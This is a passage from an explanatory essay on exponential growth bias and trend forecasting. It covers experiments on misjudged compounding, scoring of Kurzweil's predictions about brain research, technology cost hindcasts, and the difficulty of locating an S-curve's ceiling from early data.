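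Wagenaar and Timmers then asked whether more data would help. They gave 128 psychology students at Leiden 20 seconds per problem and showed them the same growth as three, five or seven numbers. More numbers made the answers worse. Students who saw three numbers gave estimates about three times as high as students who saw seven. The fitted β was close to zero in all groups, so seeing fewer numbers raised the estimates without making students more sensitive to the rate of growth. Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted this result from the theory that people judge growth by the first few differences in a series, which are smaller when the points are closer together.

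*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) calls the 1975 study seriously flawed and warns researchers against citing it without checking it. Relying on the study's exact percentages would be a mistake, but other researchers have since found the same kind of error with different tasks.

### Loans and savings

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, brought the bias into economics. They used American household surveys from 1977 and 1983, in which people estimated the total cost of repaying a $1,000 purchase in twelve monthly instalments and then the interest rate those payments implied. Stango and Zinman found that 98 per cent of people underestimated the rate, according to Levy and Tasoff in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less.

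However, this question is a rather indirect test of exponential growth bias. Suppose someone puts the total at $1,200. The borrower owes the full $1,000 only at the start, so the extra $200 means a true annual rate of about 35 per cent even before compounding, not the 20 per cent it looks like. Many respondents may simply have forgotten that the debt shrinks. Levy and Tasoff add that the answers depend on what interest rates people think are normal, and that nobody paid the respondents for accuracy.

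In their own, more direct experiment, they recruited 569 people from a panel representative of the US population, asked them ten questions and paid for accurate answers. In one question, an asset starts at $100 and grows by 10 per cent per period, and participants had to work out its value after 20 periods. Participants answered online, had a week to finish and could use calculators or ask friends.

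Levy and Tasoff measure accuracy with a single number, α. For a constant interest rate i over T periods, they assume that a person perceives the growth multiple as

(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)·i·T

At α = 1 the formula gives correct compound growth, and at α = 0 it gives linear growth. In between, people value the asset as if part of the interest earned nothing further. After 20 periods, someone with an α of 1 values the $100 asset at $673, and someone with an α of 0 values it at $300. The median participant had an α of 0.6, which gives $401. About a third of participants had an α of 0, and 96 per cent were below 1. After one period the formula gives the right answer whatever α is, and three-quarters of participants answered a one-period question exactly right, so their difficulty was with compounding rather than with percentages themselves.

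The errors were much smaller than those in the number-series experiments. On questions where the model predicts underestimation, the median answer was about 30 per cent too low. The participants had more time and could use tools, and the quantities grew much less, but most people still answered too low. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants likewise expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years.

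### A worked item from the pandemic

Researchers could use COVID-19 as a familiar example of exponential growth. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked for intuitive estimates of how a disease would spread. They told one group the daily growth rate and another the doubling time. The correct answers are for 974 initial cases over 30 days. The last two rows of the table cover participants' estimates of how many cases slower growth would prevent.

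| What participants were told | Correct answer | Median answer | Share biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% growth a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% growth a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| Growth slows from 26% to 9% a day | 986,330 | 8,600 | 94% |
| Doubling time rises from 3 to 8 days | 984,271 | 82,000 | 87% |

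With cases growing by 26 per cent a day for 30 days, the correct answer was 999,253. The median answer was 15,000, or 1.5 per cent of that. Levy and Tasoff's formula gives 15,000 when α is about 0.31. Purely linear growth (α = 0) would have given about 8,600, so the median participant allowed for some compounding, but very little. An answer of 15,000 corresponds to growth of 9.5 per cent a day, or just under four doublings in the 30 days instead of ten.

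The last two rows show that people also badly underestimate how much a lower growth rate reduces the final number. Exponential growth bias explains some of this, because anyone who thinks that fast growth leads to 15,000 cases cannot think that slowing it would prevent a million. But in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between two-thirds and three-quarters of participants, depending on the wording, gave a number of prevented cases that was smaller than even the difference between their own estimates for fast and slow growth.

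*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of American participants, run in March 2020. In the first, people guessed the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7 per cent. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. This study tested memory as well as judgement, since people who hadn't followed the news could get the curve wrong without misunderstanding exponential growth. The other two studies tested ways to correct the misperception.

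### What reduces the bias

Stating a doubling time instead of a growth rate is among the most effective remedies. In Schonger and Sele's fast-growing case, it raised the median answer from 15,000 to 256,000, or from about four doublings to eight, which is still a quarter of the correct number. With doubling times, the median answer for slow growth was slightly too high.

Lammers and colleagues also found that short instructions helped. In their second study, participants' estimates of past cases curved more steeply when they were given a three-sentence warning that people forget the acceleration and told that cases were doubling every three days. In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, and predicted the number 15 days ahead. Participants who worked through the period in three-day steps gave final estimates 173 per cent higher than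 those who answered in one go. Both methods also increased support for social distancing.

The success of small steps is surprising, because Wagenaar and Timmers report that in earlier experiments, extending a series year by year did not reduce the bias. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were more ready to learn about a threat that affected them personally. A simpler explanation is that each step in their study was exactly one doubling, so participants only had to multiply by two. People extending a number series first had to work out the growth factor, and if their estimate was too low, applying it year by year would not correct it.

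Another remedy is to show the inverse of the quantity. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people did considerably better when the numbers fell instead of rising. With falling numerical series, about a quarter of participants gave answers that met the statistical standard. For computing, this could mean showing the falling price of a calculation instead of the rising number of calculations a dollar buys.

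Changing the axis has mixed effects. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people predicted the course of an epidemic from graphs. They underestimated it most on linear axes, especially when the epidemic was already well advanced, and came much closer on logarithmic ones. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended the trends in scatterplots. They were accurate on linear trends but underestimated exponential ones. A logarithmic axis reduced the error, as did a clean curve instead of scattered points.

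In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, participants underestimated growth on a linear axis but overestimated it on a logarithmic one. They also read values off the logarithmic graph less accurately, because they treated its unequally spaced tick marks as equal steps. Charts of AI progress usually have logarithmic axes, so we can't assume that their readers underestimate the growth.

Some plausible remedies failed. Levy and Tasoff showed 185 participants an adjustable graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rates, but they did no better than the 384 who saw no graph. In a later experiment, Levy and Tasoff gave students a spreadsheet, which did not significantly improve their answers either.

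### Expertise and overconfidence

General education offers little protection against this bias. Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between α and either education or age in their US sample. Knowing mathematics seems to help, since Ciccione and colleagues found a smaller bias among people who knew more of it. This makes sense because a person who recognises compound growth can apply the formula, which schooling in other subjects doesn't teach.

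People are also poor judges of their own accuracy. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (2016), Levy and Tasoff asked 96 students 32 questions. The students had no calculators and could earn up to $25 for accuracy. Those who answered without help earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth at least $13.67 to them, but they were willing to pay only $5.70 for it. By this measure 86 per cent were overconfident. Those with the lowest α, who most needed help, tended to be the most overconfident and therefore the least likely to look for it.

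Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, found strong overconfidence even among financially literate business students. The students answered the same 14 questions twice, first without a calculator and then with one. The researchers attributed the errors that remained the second time to conceptual problems, such as not knowing how to combine several growth processes, because mental arithmetic could not explain them. On average, the students offered too much for the calculator, and their offers had little to do with how much it helped on a given question. They knew that some questions were hard, but not whether the difficulty lay in the arithmetic or in setting up the problem.

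These results are more relevant to intuitive judgements of AI progress than to formal forecasts. A forecaster who fits an exponential curve and extends it by computer avoids the arithmetic error but may still choose the wrong curve. The experiments described here used abstract numbers, money and epidemics, not AI trends, so applying the results to AI is an inference.

### Misjudging growth and doubting a trend

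Experimenters can call a low answer wrong because they fix the rule of growth. Wagenaar and Timmers asked their students to assume that "the process goes on uninhibited", and Levy and Tasoff stated the interest rate as a certainty. Outside the laboratory, nobody can guarantee that the rate will hold. Schonger and Sele note that the exponential processes they have in mind have limited room to grow, and that logistic models may suit the long run better. People who expect a slowdown are considering a possibility that the experiments deliberately exclude.

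Suppose an AI time horizon of 16 hours doubles every four months. After two years it will have doubled six times, to 1,024 hours. Now suppose two people both predict 128 hours. The first accepts the four-month doubling time but underestimates the result, which is exponential growth bias. The second expects the doubling time to lengthen to eight months, which allows only three doublings and gives 128 hours. She may be wrong about the trend, but she has calculated the growth correctly. Because both biased and unbiased reasoning can lead to the same prediction, we need to know what doubling time a sceptic expects before we can attribute their prediction to the bias.

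The experiments support Kurzweil's view that most people have poor intuitions about compound growth, but they cannot settle his dispute with his critics about the brain. Poor intuition can also mislead people who expect rapid progress. In the example, lengthening the doubling time from four months to eight reduces the result from 1,024 hours to 128. Schonger and Sele's participants greatly underestimated the effect of a similar change, so an enthusiast who relies on intuition may accept that growth will slow somewhat and still expect far too much progress.

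## How past forecasts from trends turned out

Many forecasts from real trends can now be checked because their dates have passed. Some forecasters expected growth that never came, while others announced a levelling-off decades too early. This section starts with Kurzweil's forecasts about the brain because he gave both dates and rates.

### Brain research against Kurzweil's dates

In May 2006 Kurzweil wrote that researchers would reverse-engineer the operating principles of the brain's several hundred regions "within about twenty years". That period ended in May 2026, although his later date of about 2030 has not yet arrived. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, named the trends behind the forecast. He wrote that the cost of sequencing DNA had halved every year since 1990, and that both the resolution of brain scanning and the amount of data on the brain were doubling every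 year.

His claim about sequencing held up best. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $1,200 in late 2015, a halving roughly every ten months. By 2022 the estimate was still a little over $500, so the halving time had lengthened to about five years. In 2025 at least one maker of sequencing machines advertised genomes for less than $100. The price may be falling quickly again, but an advertised price can leave out costs that the institute counts.

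The cost of mapping the brain's wiring has fallen much more slowly. Such a map, called a connectome, shows every neuron in a nervous system and the connections between them. Researchers completed the first in 1986, for the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that the worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, compared with about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. That is a 165-fold fall in 39 years, which means the cost halved about every five years.

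The largest complete connectome so far, published in September 2026, maps the brain of a male fruit fly. The fly has 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Counts of its connections range from about 125 million in IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* to more than 300 million in The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, half a million times as many as the fly. The number of neurons in the largest complete connectome has doubled nine times in the forty years since the worm's was mapped, and it would have to double nineteen more times to reach the human brain's.

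Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 the cost of mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. More than 95 per cent of the total is therefore for human labour, which doesn't get cheaper every year as computing does. Kurzweil's premise that brain science has become an information technology fits the imaging much better than the checking.

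AI could change this, since it already does much of the tracing. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost will approach $1 per neuron by 2030. To fall from $100 to $1 in five years, the cost would have to halve every nine months, about seven times as fast as its average rate since 1986.

A connectome also leaves out how the neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the capacity to record neural activity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. Kurzweil said that data on the brain were doubling every year. At that rate, recording capacity would have grown 130,000-fold. Nobody has yet recorded the individual electrical pulses of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

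Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes. By that standard, researchers are still working on the smallest nervous systems. They have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years, and their models of the worm reproduce specific behaviours. Models of the fly's brain reproduce the activity of some known circuits. Within days of the male fly map's release, a developer connected a simulation of it to the video game *Doom*, but, as IlSoftware.it points out, people chose which cells controlled which commands. Allen and Greaves had objected that a scan shows the parts of a brain but not how they behave. They have been right so far, because nobody can yet reliably infer what a neuron does from its structure alone.

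Kurzweil's forecast for computing power was more accurate. Research groups have run simulations approaching the scale of the human brain on large clusters of graphics chips, although with much simplified neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main thing the models lack is data, especially recordings and wiring maps from the same animal.

Kurzweil's 2006 forecast failed on any ordinary reading. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider it an open question which biological details a faithful model needs. Kurzweil could reply that understanding the brain's "principles of operation" takes less than emulating it, and researchers do understand some regions fairly well. But he wrote of several hundred regions, and nothing in the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues suggests that neuroscience is close to understanding that many.

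### AI that did not come from the brain

Today's leading AI systems are large artificial neural networks. The idea of connecting many simple units came loosely from biology, decades before anyone could scan a brain in detail. The developers of today's systems did not copy the design from a reverse-engineered brain.

In 2006 Kurzweil conceded that brain research had only recently become a major source of intelligent algorithms. He described his analysis of the brain as something like an existence proof, meaning that if researchers could learn how the brain works, they would have at least one route to the software for human-level intelligence. The failure of his brain forecast doesn't refute his forecasts about AI, because he had allowed for other routes and developers found one.

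In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most computation would go to massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that improve by imitating natural selection), and that findings from brain scans would have shaped the design of the networks. He was right to bet on neural networks when many people would have dismissed them, but wrong about genetic algorithms and about where the designs would come from. AI has mostly helped brain research rather than the reverse, and it now traces neurons for the people who map brains. Kurzweil therefore can't cite progress in AI as evidence that understanding of the brain grows exponentially. Because he expected the right result for the wrong reason, we also have less cause to trust his method next time.

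### Scoring the rest of his predictions

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* also contains a long list of predictions for 2009, which both Kurzweil and independent readers have scored. In an early count, reproduced in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he rated 89 of 108 predictions entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. In October 2010 he counted 147 predictions and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant the prediction would come true within a few years, which he thought close enough because he had made the predictions by decade.

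Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, had volunteers score the predictions in the same book. He divided them into 172 statements and recruited people through two internet forums. Eighteen people signed up and nine took part (Armstrong, *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*). Each worked through the statements in a different random order and rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group, recruited through the site Youtopia, made a separate assessment.

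In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019. This time 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false.

| Who scored the predictions | Year predicted | Statements | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
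|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Dan Luu's *futurist predictions* gives an even lower figure. Luu checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that an admirer had cited as proof of 86 per cent accuracy, and found 7 per cent of them correct.

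Much of the gap comes from Kurzweil's generous readings of his own predictions. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counts this as true because people carried small devices in their pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. He also counts his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards, reasoning that music players and cameras are computers. These readings are not absurd, but few people in 1999 would have understood the predictions that way.

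The volunteers' percentages also need caution, because the volunteers were not a random sample and some may not have known about technologies that already existed. Many of the statements also tend to be true or false together. In the 2020 exercise, five statements were called false by every volunteer who rated them, and all five concerned virtual reality or simulated touch. There is no natural pass mark either, since a forecaster can score highly by predicting only safe things. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent, mostly for taking the cautious side of other people's bets. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance for predictions this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing his own predictions.

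These scores don't directly test whether computing grows exponentially, because most of the scored statements concern products and habits, which also depend on what people want and will pay for. A forecaster can be right about the price of a calculation and still get those statements wrong. Kurzweil says his most important predictions are in his graphs, and in 2010 he reported that the computing trend had held through 2008.

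Kurzweil's forecast for life expectancy relied on an incorrect trend. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. Luu found that the actual gains at the time were about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that the long-run curve was close to a straight line or flattening. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his date for gains of more than a year per year to 2029.

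### Forecasts that flattened a trend too early

People have also repeatedly expected trends to level off too early. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, collects examples to mock the slogan that every exponential becomes an S-curve. One example is solar power. The researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted the scenarios in successive editions of the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* against what happened. Edition after edition showed the solar capacity added each year staying roughly level or even falling, but the actual amount rose from under 20 gigawatts in 2010 to over 400 in 2023, doubling about every three years.

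The agency says its main scenarios show the consequences of existing or announced policies and are not forecasts. This is a fair defence of any single edition but a weaker one of the whole series, because every edition erred in the same direction and the agency's analysts could have allowed for governments' habit of adopting new policies as solar power got cheaper.

The essay's second example is the United Nations' projections of birth rates. In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, UN demographers repeatedly projected that the decline would slow or stop soon after the latest data point, but it usually continued. The decline was closer to linear than exponential, so their error was predicting a turning point too early, not underestimating compound growth. They were right that birth rates cannot fall below zero and must level off somewhere, but knowing this did not let them predict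 when the decline would end. It may recently have ended in South Korea, where the rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023 and has since risen slightly.

Global oil production is a more instructive case because the forecast came from an explicit bell-shaped curve and at first seemed to work. If the total amount of oil extracted to date follows a logistic curve, the amount extracted per year follows a bell-shaped curve. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert estimated how much oil the United States would ever yield and concluded that its production would peak between 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970 and then fell for most of the next four decades. He used the same method to predict that world production would peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year. The world produced about twice that much in 2000 and has produced more since.

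Hubbert's ceiling was an estimate of how much oil people could recover, and that amount grew as geologists found new fields and as higher prices and better methods made known deposits worth exploiting. In 2018, shale drilling lifted US production above the 1970 peak that had seemed to confirm his forecast. Oil production followed something like Kurzweil's stacked S-curves. Later forecasters who expected conventional oil to peak before 2010 came closer to being right, but shale and other unconventional sources kept total production rising.

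### Trends that did stop

The same essay on sigmoids concedes that some trends do flatten, and gives the airspeed record as an example. Aircraft designers went through three or four generations of engines, each taking over as the last approached its limits. The official record was 41 kilometres per hour in 1906 and about 3,530 in July 1976, when an American SR-71 set the record for a jet aircraft that still stands. Over those seventy years, the record doubled about every eleven years. If it had kept doubling at that rate, it would now be over 80,000 kilometres per hour, more than twice Earth's escape velocity.

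The rocket-powered X-15 flew about twice as fast as the SR-71 in 1967, so physical limits alone do not explain why progress stopped where it did. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes this to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better. A passenger gains little from flying at several times the speed of sound, and the cost is enormous. A long series of shifts from one technology to the next, much like Kurzweil's stacked S-curves in computing, therefore ended because the next technology was not worth its price.

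Processor clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes per second, grew exponentially for years and then almost stopped growing. Intel's first Pentium processor ran at 66 megahertz in 1993 and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, which means clock speeds doubled about every two years. Twenty more years at that rate would have brought them to almost 4,000 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors of 2024 reached only about 6 gigahertz.

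Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because faster chips would have overheated. For decades, chipmakers had lowered a transistor's voltage whenever they made it smaller, so a given area of chip used about the same power even when it ran faster. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. By the mid-2000s, they could not lower the voltage much further because transistors would leak too much current. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and designers used them to build several processors side by side. A forecast that extended the trend in transistor counts would have been roughly right about the counts but wrong about clock speed by a factor of several hundred.

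Luu uses this episode against Kurzweil. He recalls that semiconductor engineers so widely expected Dennard scaling to end soon that undergraduate classes discussed it, while Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and expected growth to speed up. Luu is relying on memory, and people easily overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. But the engineers had a specific reason, expressible in volts and watts, to expect this trend to break, unlike the forecasters who kept predicting that solar power's growth would level off.

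### Tests on many technologies at once

Anyone can find cases like these for either side, so a fair test has to apply the same rule to a large set of trends. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using the inflation-adjusted costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with records of 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting, which means they fitted a rule to the data up to some past year, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This is an out-of-sample test because the rule is tested on data that weren't used to fit it.

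Nagy and colleagues compared six rules. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Goddard's rule replaces cumulative production with the current year's production, on the theory that savings come from large factories. The other three were combinations or variants of these. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A combination of the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison.

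The two leading rules perform alike because production itself usually grows exponentially. Suppose that cost c and cumulative production x follow

c = c₀ · e^(−at) and x = x₀ · e^(gt)

Eliminating the time t gives

c = c₀ · (x/x₀)^(−a/g)

which is Wright's law. If costs fall at a rate of 10 per cent a year and production grows at 30 per cent, a/g is one-third, and each doubling of production cuts the cost by about 21 per cent. As long as both growth rates hold, the data cannot show whether time or experience drives the fall in cost. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the errors of the two rules nearly always have the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between them is therefore weak confirmation of a forecast.

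Forecasting errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the rules used to forecast them. Many ordinary products improved exponentially, as computing did, but more slowly.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this kind of test into a way of calculating how wrong a trend forecast is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

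y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change. The shocks are random, with a standard deviation of K, and they are permanent: after a bad year, the cost continues from its new level and does not return to the old trend line. To forecast h years ahead, one starts from the latest value and adds h times the average yearly change over the past n years. If the shocks are independent of one another, the expected squared error of that forecast is

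E² = K² · (n − 1)/(n − 3) · (h + h²/n)

The term h comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The term h²/n comes from misjudging the slope, an error that grows with every year the line extends. The second term becomes larger than the first once the forecast is longer than the record. The fraction in the middle corrects for estimating K from the data, and it matters only for short records.

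Solar modules make a good worked example. Their price was $0.82 per watt in 2013, with a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, estimated from 33 yearly changes. A forecast for 2030 looks 17 years ahead:

- The central forecast is 0.82 · e^(−0.10 · 17), or about 15 cents.
- The squared error is 0.15² · (32/30) · (17 + 17²/33), or about 0.62, so E is about 0.79.
- Because y is a logarithm, this means a factor of e^0.79, or 2.2, in either direction. The range of one typical error runs from 7 to 33 cents.

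In practice, good and bad years tend to cluster, which makes forecast errors larger. Farmer and Lafond's fuller formula allows for this and widens the range to between 5 and 42 cents. It also gives about a 5 per cent chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. By 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for roughly 10 cents a watt, already below the central exponential forecast for 2030.

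Steeper trends tend to be much less certain. For DNA sequencing, the drift was −0.84 and K was 0.83, with only 12 yearly changes on record. The simpler formula gives a central ten-year forecast of a 4,400-fold fall in cost. The typical error is a factor of about 50 in either direction, so the range runs from about 90-fold to more than 200,000-fold. Even after a technology has improved rapidly for more than a decade, its cost ten years later can be very hard to predict.

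Farmer and Lafond tested their method with 6,391 forecasts, made from six years of data and extending up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the theory predicts, once they allowed for persistent shocks. Longer records gave better forecasts, which suggests that the rates of improvement were fairly stable. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, real progress was slightly slower than forecast, although few of the records are long enough to test this.

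How the researchers chose their technologies probably makes trends look more reliable than they are. Both teams used whatever data they could find, and people are more likely to keep long price records for products that succeed. Nagy and colleagues also required at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production, which excludes technologies that failed early. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies but kept only the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly over the whole record. A forecaster working in the middle of that record could not have known which technologies would qualify. One of the 13 they dropped was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. For decades, experts forecast its US cost at about a third of what it turned out to be.

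The sample is also skewed toward chemicals and metals, which make up 39 of the 53 technologies. Many of their records end around 1970. Only four of the technologies are electronic hardware. Farmer and Lafond expect cleaner data to improve the forecasts, since some of the current errors come from products such as television sets, whose quality changed while the records covered only price. Cleaner data may help, but it would not correct for the failures missing from the sample.

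Neither study compared exponential forecasts with S-shaped ones either. None of the rules that Nagy and colleagues tested sets a limit on progress or on how far costs can fall, so the success of Moore's law in their comparison shows only that it did about as well as other rules without limits. And because both studies measure progress by falling costs, their data would not show whether performance had stopped improving, as airspeed and clock speed did.

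## Why early data cannot show where an S-curve will flatten

*Sigmoids Behaving Badly*, a 2021 paper by Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman and Rei England, argues that fitting an S-curve to data tends to give poor forecasts of when a trend will level off and at what height, unless the data already run from before the inflection point to after it. An earlier post, *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, explains the core of the argument. The method can seem more useful for forecasting than it is because S-curves often closely fit trends that have already flattened.

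### A damping term too small to see

The argument starts from the logistic equation, written here with y for the quantity, y′ for its speed of growth, k for its initial growth rate and L for the ceiling:

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

While y is small compared with the ceiling L, the damping term in brackets is close to 1, so curves with very different ceilings start out almost the same. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and at first double every year.

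| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 24.4 | 31.0 | 32 |
| 7 | 56.4 | 113.6 | 128 |
| 10 | 91.2 | 506.2 | 1,024 |

After three years, the quantity with a ceiling of 1,000 is less than 1 per cent below the one with no ceiling. After ten years, it is half as large.

Early on a logistic curve, the ceiling barely affects the doubling time. The doubling time at any moment is roughly the initial doubling time divided by the damping term. With an initial doubling time of a year and a ceiling of 1,000, the doubling time lengthens by only about two and a half days over the first three years. Few real measurements are precise enough to detect that change.

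### How a small error becomes a large one

With perfect data the problem would disappear. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three exact measurements determine it completely. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the reciprocals (1/y) of three measurements taken at equal intervals, the ceiling is

L = (u₁ − 2u₂ + u₃) / (u₁u₃ − u₂²)

On an exponential curve, u₁u₃ equals u₂², so the denominator is zero. Early in a logistic curve, the denominator is nearly zero, so a tiny error in one measurement can change the estimated ceiling enormously. The next table applies the formula to the quantity whose true ceiling is 1,000, with an error only in the last of the three measurements.

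| Years measured | Last measurement 1% too low | No error | Last measurement 1% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 166 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 740 | 1,000 | 1,545 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 927 | 1,000 | 1,087 |

The inflection point comes just before year 10. By then a 1 per cent error hardly affects the estimated ceiling, but in year 3 the same error can reduce the estimate to a sixth of the true value or produce a curve with no ceiling at all.

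With larger errors, fitted S-curves tend to place the inflection point near the latest data. If the measurement in year 3 is 10 per cent too low, the formula gives a ceiling of about 19 and an inflection point only eight months away, when it is really seven years away. This happens because one low measurement looks like the start of a bend, and a bend would be visible already only if it were close to the present. The fitted ceilings are also extremely uncertain, because a slightly high next measurement can make the bend disappear.

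*Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) explains the difference between two kinds of identifiability. A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, error-free data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the noisy data that people actually have can determine it. The ceiling of a logistic curve is structurally identifiable, but it is not practically identifiable from early data. More measurements help if their errors are independent, because the errors then average out. In real records, though, errors often have a common cause. For example, a change in how a country tests for a disease affects every later count.

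### Damping that has not started yet

So far the forecaster has at least known that the curve is logistic. But many other curves also accelerate and then level off, and they differ in how damping builds up. A more general equation is

y′ = k(1 − f(y))y

where f is small when y is small and reaches 1 at the ceiling. The logistic curve is the case f(y) = y/L. It fits an epidemic if everyone has the same number of friends, picked at random from the population, and meets them equally often. When half the population has caught the disease, half of the friends an infected person meets can no longer catch it, so the growth rate is half what it was. Real people have different numbers of friends, who often know one another, and they change their behaviour during an epidemic. The damping function is then anyone's guess.

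That guess matters even if the forecaster detects a slowdown. Suppose that when y reaches 10, its growth rate is exactly 1 per cent below the initial rate. The ceiling is 1,000 if damping is proportional to y, 100 if it is proportional to the square of y, and 100,000 if it is proportional to the square root of y. The forecaster could still distinguish these cases with precise measurements at several values of y, since the slowdown grows differently in each.

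Sandberg and colleagues also consider a case in which no early measurement could locate the ceiling. There, f is zero until y reaches half the ceiling and rises to 1 only after that. For almost nine years, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year follows the exponential exactly, whether its ceiling is 1,000 or a million. Perfect, continuous measurements over that period would show only that the ceiling is at least twice the latest value.

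Delayed damping is quite plausible, because the cause of the later slowdown may be unrelated to early growth. Marketing researchers divide the buyers of a new technology into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. The first two groups make all the early purchases, so if the later groups decide differently, early sales cannot be used to predict how many people in those groups will buy. Processor clock speeds similarly kept rising until chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage.

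### Epidemics, simulated and real

Epidemic forecasters have studied this problem closely because health authorities most want to know the ceiling, the total number of people who will fall ill. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) simulated an epidemic that followed a slightly modified logistic curve and ended after 20,000 cases. They created 500 noisy versions of the record, fitted the curve to longer and longer stretches of each and calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals.

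The fits determined the growth rate before new cases peaked, which is the inflection point of the cumulative total. But the upper end of the typical interval for the ceiling was at least ten times the lower end until the data neared or passed the peak. In the noisier simulations, uncertainty about the ceiling could even increase when growth began to slow, and it fell sharply only once the data extended past the peak.

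These results are optimistic, because Karami and colleagues fitted the same formula that had generated the data. Even so, some narrow intervals were unreliable. They tested several epidemic models, and the longest record gave a narrow interval for a parameter in 104 cases. In 27 of these, the interval contained the true value less than 90 per cent of the time. For the 1918 influenza epidemic in San Francisco, they allowed the ceiling to vary only between 28,310 and 30,000, a range based on the complete epidemic. This suited their study of the other parameters, but nobody could have known the range while the epidemic was running.

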